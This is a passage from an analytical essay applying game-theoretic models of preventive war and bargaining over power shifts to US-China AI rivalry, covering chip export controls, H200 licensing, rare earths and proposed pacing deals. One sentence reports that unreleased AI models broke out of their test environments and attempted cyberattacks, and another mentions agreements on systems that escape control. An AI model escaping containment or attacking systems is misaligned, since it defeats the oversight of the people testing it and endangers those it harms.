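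To estimate that chance, researchers have to include the wars that did not happen. The motive for preventive war seems powerful in July 1914, but Mulligan (2014), in *Restraints on preventive war before 1914*, finds that the great powers considered such a war several times between 1871 and 1913 and rejected it each time. He examines four of these occasions, including a crisis between Germany and France in 1875 and the period from 1886 to 1888, when German and Austrian staff officers demanded attacks on France and Russia.

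Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, also observes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and attributes the difference to the type of government. He finds that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one. Levy considers this too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly for preventive reasons, and attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from building nuclear weapons. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, and Washington gave the nuclear programme as one of several reasons. Neither Egypt nor Iran was a great power, so these cases do not show whether a democracy would fight a rival of its own size to stop it from growing.

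The political scientist Dong Sun Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries and argues that war depends mainly on whether the declining state has a manoeuvre or an attrition strategy. A state with a manoeuvre strategy expects to win quickly by movement and surprise, while one with an attrition strategy expects to wear its enemy down. A plan for quick victory makes the declining state's leaders more confident, gives them an opportunity they are afraid to lose, and increases the concessions the rising state would have to make for peace. A state that can foresee only a long war is more willing to settle. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 both had plans for a quick opening blow. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants war has reason to look for such a plan.

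Large statistical studies have trouble measuring the shifts in power that leaders fear. Levy criticises work such as Douglas Lemke's 2003 study for combining military, economic and demographic strength in a single index, because leaders have often worried about one particular kind of power. Germany worried about Russian troops in 1914, and Japan worried about American industry in 1941. In the 1930s France feared the German army, while Britain feared the German air force. Standard indicators also miss sudden jumps, such as the completion of a railway or a purchase of arms. A study that finds no link between shifting power and war may therefore have measured a kind of power that leaders were not watching.

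### Arming in secret

A declining state may also attack because it cannot see whether its rival is arming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study shifts in power that result from a decision to build weapons, like the one feared from Iran. A government can decide not to build them if it expects to be attacked for doing so.

Suppose that A's chance of winning is 40 per cent and will rise to 90 per cent only if A arms. If B can see A arming, B will attack, and A will end with 0.7. If A does not arm, it will get 0.9, so it chooses not to. The threat of preventive war prevents the shift in power, and the two stay at peace.

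If B cannot see what A is doing, A is tempted to arm in secret. A then has to offer only 0.6 in the first period and ends with 1.4, as it does when B fails to notice its rise. B knows this, so it may attack on weak evidence, even if A has not armed. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to be fought without proof that the target was arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which searches found no working programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

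This makes secrecy riskier for a rising state than the advice to hide one's strength suggests. A state that has not armed would be safer if it could prove that to a suspicious rival.

### Giving ground instead

Declining states can respond in other ways. Gilpin mentions higher taxes, better use of existing resources, and retrenchment, which means giving up commitments the state can no longer sustain. The Byzantine Empire abandoned exposed western provinces and survived for centuries. Imperial China held off invaders for long periods by improving its economy and technology faster than its neighbours did.

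Retrenchment has its own dangers. Allies who see their protector weakening look for better terms elsewhere, and a state that receives help may later use it against the giver. The Romans brought the Goths into the empire to defend its borders and taught them Roman methods of war, which the Goths then used against Rome. Gilpin considers concessions to the rising state the hardest form of retrenchment to manage, because each one may signal weakness and invite further demands.

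Concessions can still succeed. In the decades before 1914, Britain gave way to the rising United States, and the two countries ended a century of hostility. Concessions to Germany failed in the 1930s, but a preventive war had drawbacks too. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France might have driven them out. Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders held back partly because they thought a military victory would leave an unstable settlement that few considered legitimate. Germany would still have had the population and industry to rise again, so Britain and France would have had to keep it weak for as long as they feared it.

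## The case for settling early by limiting the shift in power

A rising state can remove its rival's reason for a preventive war by giving up some of the strength it expects to gain. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister, Choiseul, wanted to rebuild the French navy without frightening Britain into attacking first, so he held it at two-thirds the size of the British fleet. Chadefaux uses this example to ask why two states don't bargain over a shift in power when it would lead to a war they both want to avoid, a question that most bargaining models leave out.

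### Dividing the sources of power

In the two-period model, A and B divide only a prize, and A's chance of winning a war grows on its own. Chadefaux also lets them divide capabilities, such as ships, missiles or troops near a border. A's share of these capabilities at the end of the first period sets its chance of winning in the second, from zero if it has none to certainty if it has them all. A now proposes how to divide both the prize and the capabilities. Chadefaux proves that the two states then never fight, however large the shift would otherwise have been.

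In the case that ended in war, A's chance of winning was going to rise from 40 to 90 per cent, and A ended with 0.7. Suppose that A instead scraps enough weapons in the first period to hold its later chance to 80 per cent. If A also gives B the whole first prize, B ends with 1.1 in peace, as much as it expects from war, so it no longer gains by fighting. A gets nothing in the first period and 0.9 in the second, which is 0.2 more than it got in the case that ended in war.

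A smaller cut would not be enough. If A stopped at 85 per cent, B would get at most 1.05 from peace and would attack. A deeper cut leaves A no worse off, as long as it makes the offers. If it caps itself at 60 per cent, it has to give B only 0.8 of the first prize. It then keeps 0.2 now and takes 0.7 later, which again adds up to 0.9. A therefore has little reason to set its cap as high as B will tolerate, and a lower cap leaves a margin for error if the two sides have misjudged the odds.

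A cap can succeed where a promise of good terms fails. Earlier, A wanted to promise B a share of 0.55 in each period, but B knew A could take more once A was stronger. With a cap, A still demands everything its strength allows in the second period, but it is weaker than it would have been without the cap. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes this weakness of promises in the case of AI, where a penalty that looks large today might not deter the United States once AI had given it a decisive advantage over every other country. A cap would keep it from gaining that advantage.

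However, the cap has to last. In Chadefaux's model, a division of capabilities holds until the next round of bargaining. If A could rebuild its weapons before then, or had hidden some of them, B would again be relying on a promise. Warships suit this kind of bargain because a fleet takes years to build and its crews need long training.

### Bargains over power in practice

The United States limited its own rise at sea after the First World War. Britain still had the largest navy, but the American economy had outgrown the British one, and Washington had announced that it would build a fleet "second to none". In July 1919 Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, wrote that relations between the two countries were beginning to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war. The United States then called a conference that produced the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited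 five navies. The Americans destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to comply.

The case shows that a rising state will sometimes accept a cap, but nobody knows whether Britain would have gone to war without the treaty. Japan also signed it, and still went to war with Britain and the United States in 1941.

A rising state can also restore the balance by strengthening its rival. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria so much that it considered war. Russia looked for ways to compensate the Austrians, and in the partition of 1772 Austria received part of Poland, which had no say in the bargain.

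In 1951, France, Germany and other countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community. They put their coal and steel industries, which any large war would require, under a common High Authority. The Authority had no force of its own, but it could inspect and impose fines. Chadefaux argues that inspection was useful because France and Germany would each learn early if the other began to cheat. The arrangement also let Germany's economy keep growing, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had held it back.

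Chadefaux suspects that this kind of restraint is much more common than it appears in the historical record, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may never start to build. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion about states whose rivals can see them arming. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any war that did not happen could count as evidence for it.

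### When the prize is itself a source of power

Land is valuable in itself and also a source of military strength, because it supplies people, factories and defensible positions. A state that gives up land therefore loses both, whereas a state that scraps a warship loses only military strength. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each period, the first state chooses a new border, and the second accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on the land it held in the previous period.

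Fearon finds that if the odds of winning a war change smoothly with the amount of land held, the second state does not fight over the first strip, even though each loss makes the next one harder to resist. The first state can always find a demand so small that the second does no better by fighting. It therefore takes the land a slice at a time, a method known as salami tactics.

Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and that war costs the second state as much as one period's use of all the land. The slice that the first state can take in each period is

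c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>,

where c is that cost and δ is again the value of the next period relative to this one. With c at 1 and δ at 0.9, the slice is 1 per cent of the land. A first state that starts with half the land holds nine-tenths of it after 40 periods, and in the end it takes everything.

If land had no effect on power, the first state could take c(1 − δ), or 10 per cent, at once, but could then take no more. The fear of future demands therefore makes the second state resist harder at the start. It still gives up its land step by step, because at each step fighting a war would leave it no better off than conceding the next piece.

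How far the concessions go depends on how much each gain in land raises a state's chance of winning. Suppose that near an even split, each extra 1 per cent of the land adds two percentage points to that chance, a situation Fearon calls offence dominance. With the same costs and discounting, if the first state starts with more than 40 per cent of the land, it eventually eliminates its rival. If it starts with less, it has to keep giving land away until it has very little left. Small advantages grow because each gain in land brings a larger gain in strength.

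Under defence dominance, extra land adds less to a state's chance of winning a war. If each additional 1 per cent of the land adds only half a percentage point, the two states move towards a stable division of 70 to 30 from almost any starting point. A first state that held 90 per cent of the land would have only a 70 per cent chance of winning, so its rival could credibly threaten war and get some land back. The first state ends with more than half only because it makes all the offers. Fearon shows that similar patterns appear under many other bargaining procedures, as long as the border keeps moving in one direction.

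A deal that prevents war may only slow the weaker side's disappearance. If small gains in AI brought large gains in power, a government that was behind would have reason to refuse even minor concessions that added to its rival's lead, unless it received something to offset them.

### A river between two states

War becomes possible in Fearon's model if a small gain in land can sharply raise a state's chance of winning the next war. For example, a river might divide the land equally and protect both sides. The first state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, but would be certain to win the next one if it gained any land across the river. With δ still at 0.9, holding all the land for ever is worth 10, and war again costs each side 1. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the first state, while keeping half the land for ever is worth only 5, so it is willing to fight.

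The second state can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from war. If it gives up even a narrow strip across the river, it keeps just under half the land for one period, worth at most 0.5, and then loses everything, so it fights instead. Both states would prefer to move the border once and keep it there. If the first state held 65 per cent for ever, it would have 6.5 and its rival 3.5. But the first state cannot promise to stop at 65 per cent, because it could demand the rest as soon as it had crossed the river.

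Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory that might have such an effect, and Chadefaux cites a country's first nuclear weapon. A state cannot acquire half a first bomb, so a cap may leave it either too strong to reassure its rival or so weak that it would itself have reason to fear the future.

Concessions that can be made only in fixed steps can cause the same problem, even if the steps are small. A government that cares enough about the distant future may prefer war to a small loss that weakens it permanently. But in both cases, one state must already prefer war to the existing division. In Fearon's examples, this happens when power is moderately unequal, because neither side has much to gain from fighting when power is roughly balanced, and a very weak state gains little by resisting.

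### Why states fail to make such bargains

The rising state may need its capabilities for something other than war. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI poses the same problem because the models that strengthen an army also raise productivity in companies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, argues that inspectors could count and cap missiles, but that AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, including energy, talent and chips. This objection is strongest against a cap on AI as a whole. A limit on a few dangerous uses would require the rising state to give up less, but it would also be less reassuring to its rival.

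Fearon's peaceful result also depends on the two states caring equally about the future. Chadefaux shows that they may fight if the rising state is less patient. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 40 per cent now. Getting 0.2 of the first prize would raise that chance to 60 per cent in the second period, and getting 0.3 would raise it to 70 per cent. If both states value the two periods equally, A can take 0.2 now and 0.7 later. B then gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, as much as it expects from war.

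But if A's leaders care only about the present, war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to them, so they will not accept 0.2. If A takes 0.3, B can expect only 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 in total, so it fights. Impatience in the rising state makes peace harder to keep because that state has to wait for its reward, whereas impatience in the declining state made peace easier to keep when the United States tolerated China's growth.

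Chadefaux suggests that autocrats look further ahead than elected leaders, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States and China would be such a pair if the American lead in AI were growing. But he admits that nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future, so this remains a conjecture.

Third countries can make a cap not worthwhile, because a state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour also weakens itself against the others. In the two-period example, A gains 0.2 by capping itself. If the same cut would make it lose more than 0.2 in its disputes with other states, A does better to keep its weapons and fight B. The problem gets worse with each additional rival. Chadefaux leaves alliances out of his model, although an ally might make up for some of the strength A gives away.

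A country's own citizens may value its arms or territory for reasons unrelated to bargaining. In 1930 the government of Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a naval agreement in London that followed up the Washington treaty. Many officers and right-wing politicians saw this as a betrayal, and an assassin tried to kill him that year. A government's willingness to make arms cuts may also not reassure a rival enough if a military faction could take power and abandon them.

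Some sources of power are impossible to hand over. A government cannot give away half of its officers' experience, or make its scientists forget what they know. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to, because skill and knowledge win wars only in combination with material things, which states can limit. He suggests that power might depend on the two together, for example as

M<sup>a</sup> × I<sup>1−a</sup>,

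where M stands for material capabilities and I for immaterial ones. If a is one half and a country's knowledge becomes four times as useful, it can keep its power constant by cutting its material capabilities to a quarter. That is possible on paper, but a government would have to accept ever deeper cuts as its knowledge improved. A limit on AI hardware would have to tighten in the same way as the software became more efficient.

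### Settling while ahead

In 2025 and 2026 several writers urged Washington to reach an agreement with China on AI soon, while American models were still better. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that export controls could only postpone the day when China had very powerful AI, even if it never equalled America's. China had the engineers and mainly lacked computing power, which Brundage and Werner did not think the United States could withhold for ever. They wanted a deal before Beijing turned its whole industrial base to AI. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they argued, China could build a giant data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could.

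The argument became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a few institutions access to Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written a month before the Beijing summit, cites the view of Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months. The essay urges the United States to use this "narrow window" to establish principles for both countries. One is that a developer whose model crosses a dangerous threshold should give others time to strengthen their defences. Another is that Beijing should promise the same restraint if its models overtake American ones. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) also warns that the United States could fall behind, but its main remedy is to attract more foreign talent.

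This argument starts from a different premise than the models of Chadefaux and Fearon. In the two-period model, the rising state offers to limit its power because it fears an attack. Those who want to settle before parity treat the United States as the state about to decline, and want it to secure good terms before its advantage disappears. China, as the rising state, would have less reason to sign.

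Suppose that the United States can get 0.6 of the benefits in this period and 0.5 in the next, once China has caught up. China then expects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 over the two periods if the countries bargain again later, so it will refuse any lasting settlement that gives it less than 0.45 in each period. If it accepts 0.45, the United States gets 0.55 twice, or 1.1, the same total as without a lasting deal. The United States therefore gains little by negotiating a lasting settlement from a lead that both sides expect to vanish. Settling early would bring it better terms if China underestimated its own progress, or if the United States could credibly threaten to stop China from catching up. An early settlement could also benefit both countries by averting a disaster in the meantime.

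Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon, relies on such a threat in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). He thinks talks in 2024 achieved nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it now has some because it controls things China needs to build the best AI. He wants a narrow agreement on the use of AI as a weapon and on systems that escape control, while the United States tightens its export controls and competes as hard as it can on everything else. This would not limit the shift in power, but the two countries might still keep the agreement because it would protect each from dangers that the other's companies could create.

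A broader deal would have to overcome China's suspicion that it would lose by signing. When Beall told a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists also believe concessions on arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to use threats to get a deal that binds both sides.

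Some arguments for acting early do not depend on whether either country is gaining on the other. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, points out that only about two dozen organisations in the United States and China work at the forefront of AI, and that most have close ties to their governments. By contrast, American controls on Chinese goods in 2019 had to cover some 50,000 exporters, and trade moved to other routes. Andrade expects AI rules to become harder to enforce as commercial networks grow and more companies release models that anyone can download. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues for early talks because researchers need time to learn how to control the systems they are building.

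McGuire and Anthropic want the United States to secure a larger lead before settling, so they treat it as a state that can still rise. If it can, Chadefaux's reasoning would favour limits on American AI, and McGuire expects Beijing to want such limits once the gap is wide and growing. In the two-period model, however, the rising state has to accept limits before the shift, because its rival can still gain by attacking at that point. *Before parity* warns that China's incentive for sabotage will grow the further behind it believes it is. But the essay doubts that serious talks on controlling AI will be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities, so it proposes only a few principles and narrow exchanges before then.

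## Whether chips and computing power can be bargained over

In Chadefaux's model, two states can divide the sources of a coming shift in power between them, so they never fight over it. A similar bargain over AI would need a source of power that the two governments can count, hand over and hold back, as the naval powers could with battleships, and compute is the usual candidate.

### Why compute, and what it leaves out

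Advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Exporters need an American licence to send them to China, so Washington can count the chips it approves for each buyer, which nobody could do for engineering talent. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

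Compute is also what China seems to lack most. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former White House official, argues that China has excellent engineers, electricity and capital, so "it's just about the hardware". *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. But it rates the two sides level in AI models, so dominance in chips has not given the G7 group a lead in the models that run on them.

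Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had used far less compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that some observers concluded that efficient software had undermined the case for chip controls. But DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally, so its success did not show what a company could do without such chips.

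Chip controls also don't cover training data or models copied through distillation. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) points out that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories. *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China is expanding its use of distillation to get around the controls.

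A government also cannot take back chips that have already arrived, and those in China will keep working for years whatever Washington decides next. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

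### From a freeze to a price

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from July 2025, calls this a "freeze-in-place" strategy, in which China could buy chips up to a fixed level of performance while American companies moved ahead. For example, if China may buy chips of quality 1 and the best American chips improve from quality 2 to quality 8, the American advantage grows from two times to eight times without any new restriction. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that the controls were half of the strategy, and the other half was to build more computing capacity in the United States and with its partners.

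By setting a fixed limit on the chips China could buy, the United States tried to cap a rival's future power without its consent, and gave China nothing in return. The second Trump administration moved towards a "sliding scale", under which the limit rises as China's own best chips improve. This lets Nvidia always offer Chinese customers something slightly better than Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The administration argued that a fixed limit would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market as soon as its chips reached that limit. But as Rhodium Group observes, a sliding scale gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each advance by Huawei puts pressure on Washington to relax the controls.

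The first test was the H20, which Nvidia had designed in 2023 to comply with the controls. It has too little computing power to train large models well, but it has plenty of memory, so it is good for inference (running trained models). Washington restricted the chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Officials then said for the first time that the restriction had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted it in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

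Rhodium's analysts distinguish foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry permanently, from transactional ones, which Washington imposes so that it can trade them away. The H20 ban at first looked foundational but ended up transactional. That makes it harder for Beijing to tell whether any later control is meant to last or to be traded away.

In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips to China if they gave the Treasury 15 per cent of the revenue. President Trump had first asked for 20 per cent. In December he cleared the H200, a much more capable chip, in return for a 25 per cent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, accepts that people genuinely disagree about whether denying chips slows China or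 speeds up its self-reliance. She argues that the administration was "auctioning access to the highest bidder" rather than taking part in that debate.

Chris McGuire called the H200 decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy", and Rush Doshi called it "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Officials replied that Nvidia had already superseded the H200 with its Blackwell chips. It had, but AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* points out that H200s still power a good share of the biggest AI supercomputers. A Chinese company with enough H200s might train models that compete with American ones, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million.

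The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the three months to 25 October 2026. Washington's quarter of that would be $600 million. This was a low price for a source of power, because the chips will add to China's capabilities for years after Washington has spent the money.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

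Beijing won access to the H200 but kept most of the chips out. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

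AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan, so weak demand did not cause the backlog. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

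One explanation for why China turned down American chips, even though it is behind, is that they would make it stronger now but weaken its bargaining position later. Lutnick had said openly that he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Washington had also banned the H20 chip and allowed it again within four months, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that supplies would continue.

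Suppose Chinese companies would have 4 units of compute this period and 8 in the next if they relied on domestic chips. Imports would raise the first figure to 7, but they would also take customers from Huawei. In the next period, China would then have 8 units if the imports continued and only 3 if Washington cut them off. Over both periods, relying on domestic chips gives China 12 units, while importing gives it 15 if the imports continue and 10 if they are cut off. Importing is therefore better only if the chance of a cut-off is below 60 per cent. Even if Washington never cut off the imports, it could demand concessions worth up to 5 units for letting them continue.

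The actual policy was closer to rationing than to refusal. Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million units of a less powerful Nvidia product that the controls allow. Beijing seems willing to depend on American chips where it has no alternative, as long as Huawei keeps a large market at home.

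Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them abroad, which made official imports easier to do without. Beijing's willingness to leave 600,000 good chips in storage may therefore reflect these other sources of compute more than a belief that AI will not decide the balance of power soon.

### China's own levers

China's main leverage against the United States is its hold on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In April 2025, during a rapid exchange of tariffs, it added seven of them to its export control list. Later that spring, after Washington had told companies that using Huawei's AI chips would violate American export rules, Beijing restricted licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. Washington looked for something to trade in return, such as its restriction on exports of chip-design software, which it later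 withdrew.

In South Korea on 30 October 2025, the two governments agreed to a truce. Washington suspended a rule that extended its export bans to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its latest rare-earth restrictions. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes this as a "freeze-for-freeze". It resembles a renegotiated settlement, since each side suspended a restriction but kept the ability to reimpose it.

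Cutting off rare earths does damage faster than cutting off chips. A factory without rare-earth magnets may have to stop within weeks, while a laboratory that gets no new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind gradually. China's rare-earth restrictions are therefore better suited to forcing a quick concession, and American chip restrictions to changing how the AI gap develops over time. The threat of rare-earth restrictions can also deter the United States from restricting chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from December 2026, gives fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason why Washington may never fully commit to strict controls.

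On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps, and exempts technology that is already public. Since Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, the controls would give Beijing little to bargain with unless those companies published fewer of them.

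### How much compute each side has

In its December note, Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It starts from an American advantage of about six to one and projects the ratio under two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through the big American cloud companies. In the second, Washington cracks down on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

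| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement makes the American advantage in 2030 more than three times as large as it would otherwise be if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but the choice of policy matters much less if production grows fast. Chip exports therefore give the United States strong bargaining power only while China cannot make enough chips of its own, and Beijing's rationing of the H200 is a way to shorten that period.

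McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. This gap is much wider than in Rhodium's figure because McGuire counted one year's Chinese production, while Rhodium counts everything Chinese firms can use, whoever made it. Together, the two figures suggest that Chinese firms still get most of their computing power from foreign chips.

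Chinese production is hard to count. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that internal American government estimates put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 AI chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. The higher figures included chips whose main components Huawei had obtained from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year. Licensing officials know how many chips they have approved, but they have to guess how many a rival makes at home or buys through front companies. A treaty that capped compute would need some way to verify both numbers.

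### Threatening to slow China down

In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed using compute as a threat. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower AI development after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein want Washington to be ready to throttle China's progress unless China joins a pacing deal that slows both countries and does not keep China in second place forever. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) had called for collaboration, so the threat is meant to achieve the cooperation they already wanted.

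Suppose that an unrestricted race is worth 0.5 to the United States and 0.4 to China, with the other 0.1 lost to the risk of disaster. China would reject a deal that avoids this loss but gives it only 0.35. If the United States could throttle China and leave it with 0.3, China would do better to sign. But if the deal meant permanent second place, and China valued that at only 0.25, it would rather be throttled, so this threat would not work. This is a good reason to insist, as Goldstein and Salib do, that the deal be mutual.

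Washington must also be willing to carry out the threat. If throttling widens the American lead and is worth 0.55 to the United States, Washington would go ahead. But if China would respond with rare-earth restrictions that reduce that value to 0.45, Washington would do better to back down after Beijing refuses, and Beijing can foresee this. The truce of October 2025 suggests that Chinese retaliation can do enough damage to matter.

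In this example Washington could also get a deal without any threat, by offering China a little more than 0.4. But it is hard to find something to offer, because the relief from chip controls that China's representatives sought in the 2024 talks would add to China's power. A threat lets Washington avoid offering chips. But even a successful threat has to come with a promise to stop throttling if China slows down, and Beijing would have to believe that Washington would keep that promise once China had given up its chance to catch up.

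By the time Nvidia stopped its shipments, Washington had started to tighten restrictions on China's access to computing power without asking for a deal in return. On 15 November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Washington could still offer to relax these restrictions in exchange for a pacing deal. But if Beijing concludes that they will stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to get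 them relaxed.

### Chips for safety

The opposite approach is to reward China by easing chip controls in return for stronger safety commitments. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Singer argues that Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

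The bargaining models give a reason for his view. A chip raises China's future power as soon as it arrives, while China has to keep a safety promise year after year. If China broke its promise after receiving the chips, it would mainly lose the next shipment. Washington could deliver in instalments so that China always has another shipment to lose, but each instalment would make China a little less dependent on the next.

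Renting solves this problem better than selling. If a Chinese company runs its models in a data centre that an American company owns, Washington can end the arrangement as soon as China breaks its promise, and China keeps no hardware. But Beijing has tried to avoid this kind of dependence, and the more easily Washington can withdraw the computing power, the less Beijing will concede to get it. A workable exchange would need chips that Beijing values enough to make concessions for and that Washington could accept losing. So far, the H200 has not clearly met both conditions.

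Singer would rather leave chips out of the talks and discuss only extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. The two governments could compare methods of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without revealing their prompts or sensitive biological data. He sees more common ground than in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. If China wants safer models for its own sake, the United States doesn't need to offer chips in exchange.

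Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Tying the talks to chip controls would make that suspicion more plausible. The argument is convincing for tests and exchanges of information, in which neither side gives up much. It is less convincing for pacing, which would require China to give up progress it wants, so it does not fully rebut Goldstein and Salib.

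Every version of the bargain involves larger economic losses because chips also have civilian uses. China wants inference chips for factories, logistics and driverless cars, and Rhodium Group warned in 2025 that H20 sales would help China spread AI through its economy. Throttling therefore hurts the wider economy as well as China's most advanced laboratories. This makes it a stronger threat, but also makes it look to Beijing like an attack on Chinese growth. If China accepted a cap on compute, it would give up income as well as power.

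Third countries can weaken a bargain between the United States and China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that allies have usually had looser controls than the United States, so their companies can sell what American companies may not. It also notes that officials cannot effectively track chips at scale. The Dutch company ASML makes some of the most important chipmaking machines, and nearly 30 per cent of its sales go to Chinese customers. The Netherlands tightened its controls in April 2025, four months before Washington agreed to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up business to enforce a policy that the United States undermines for revenue.

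## Whether the AI gap will widen, and what disagreement about it does

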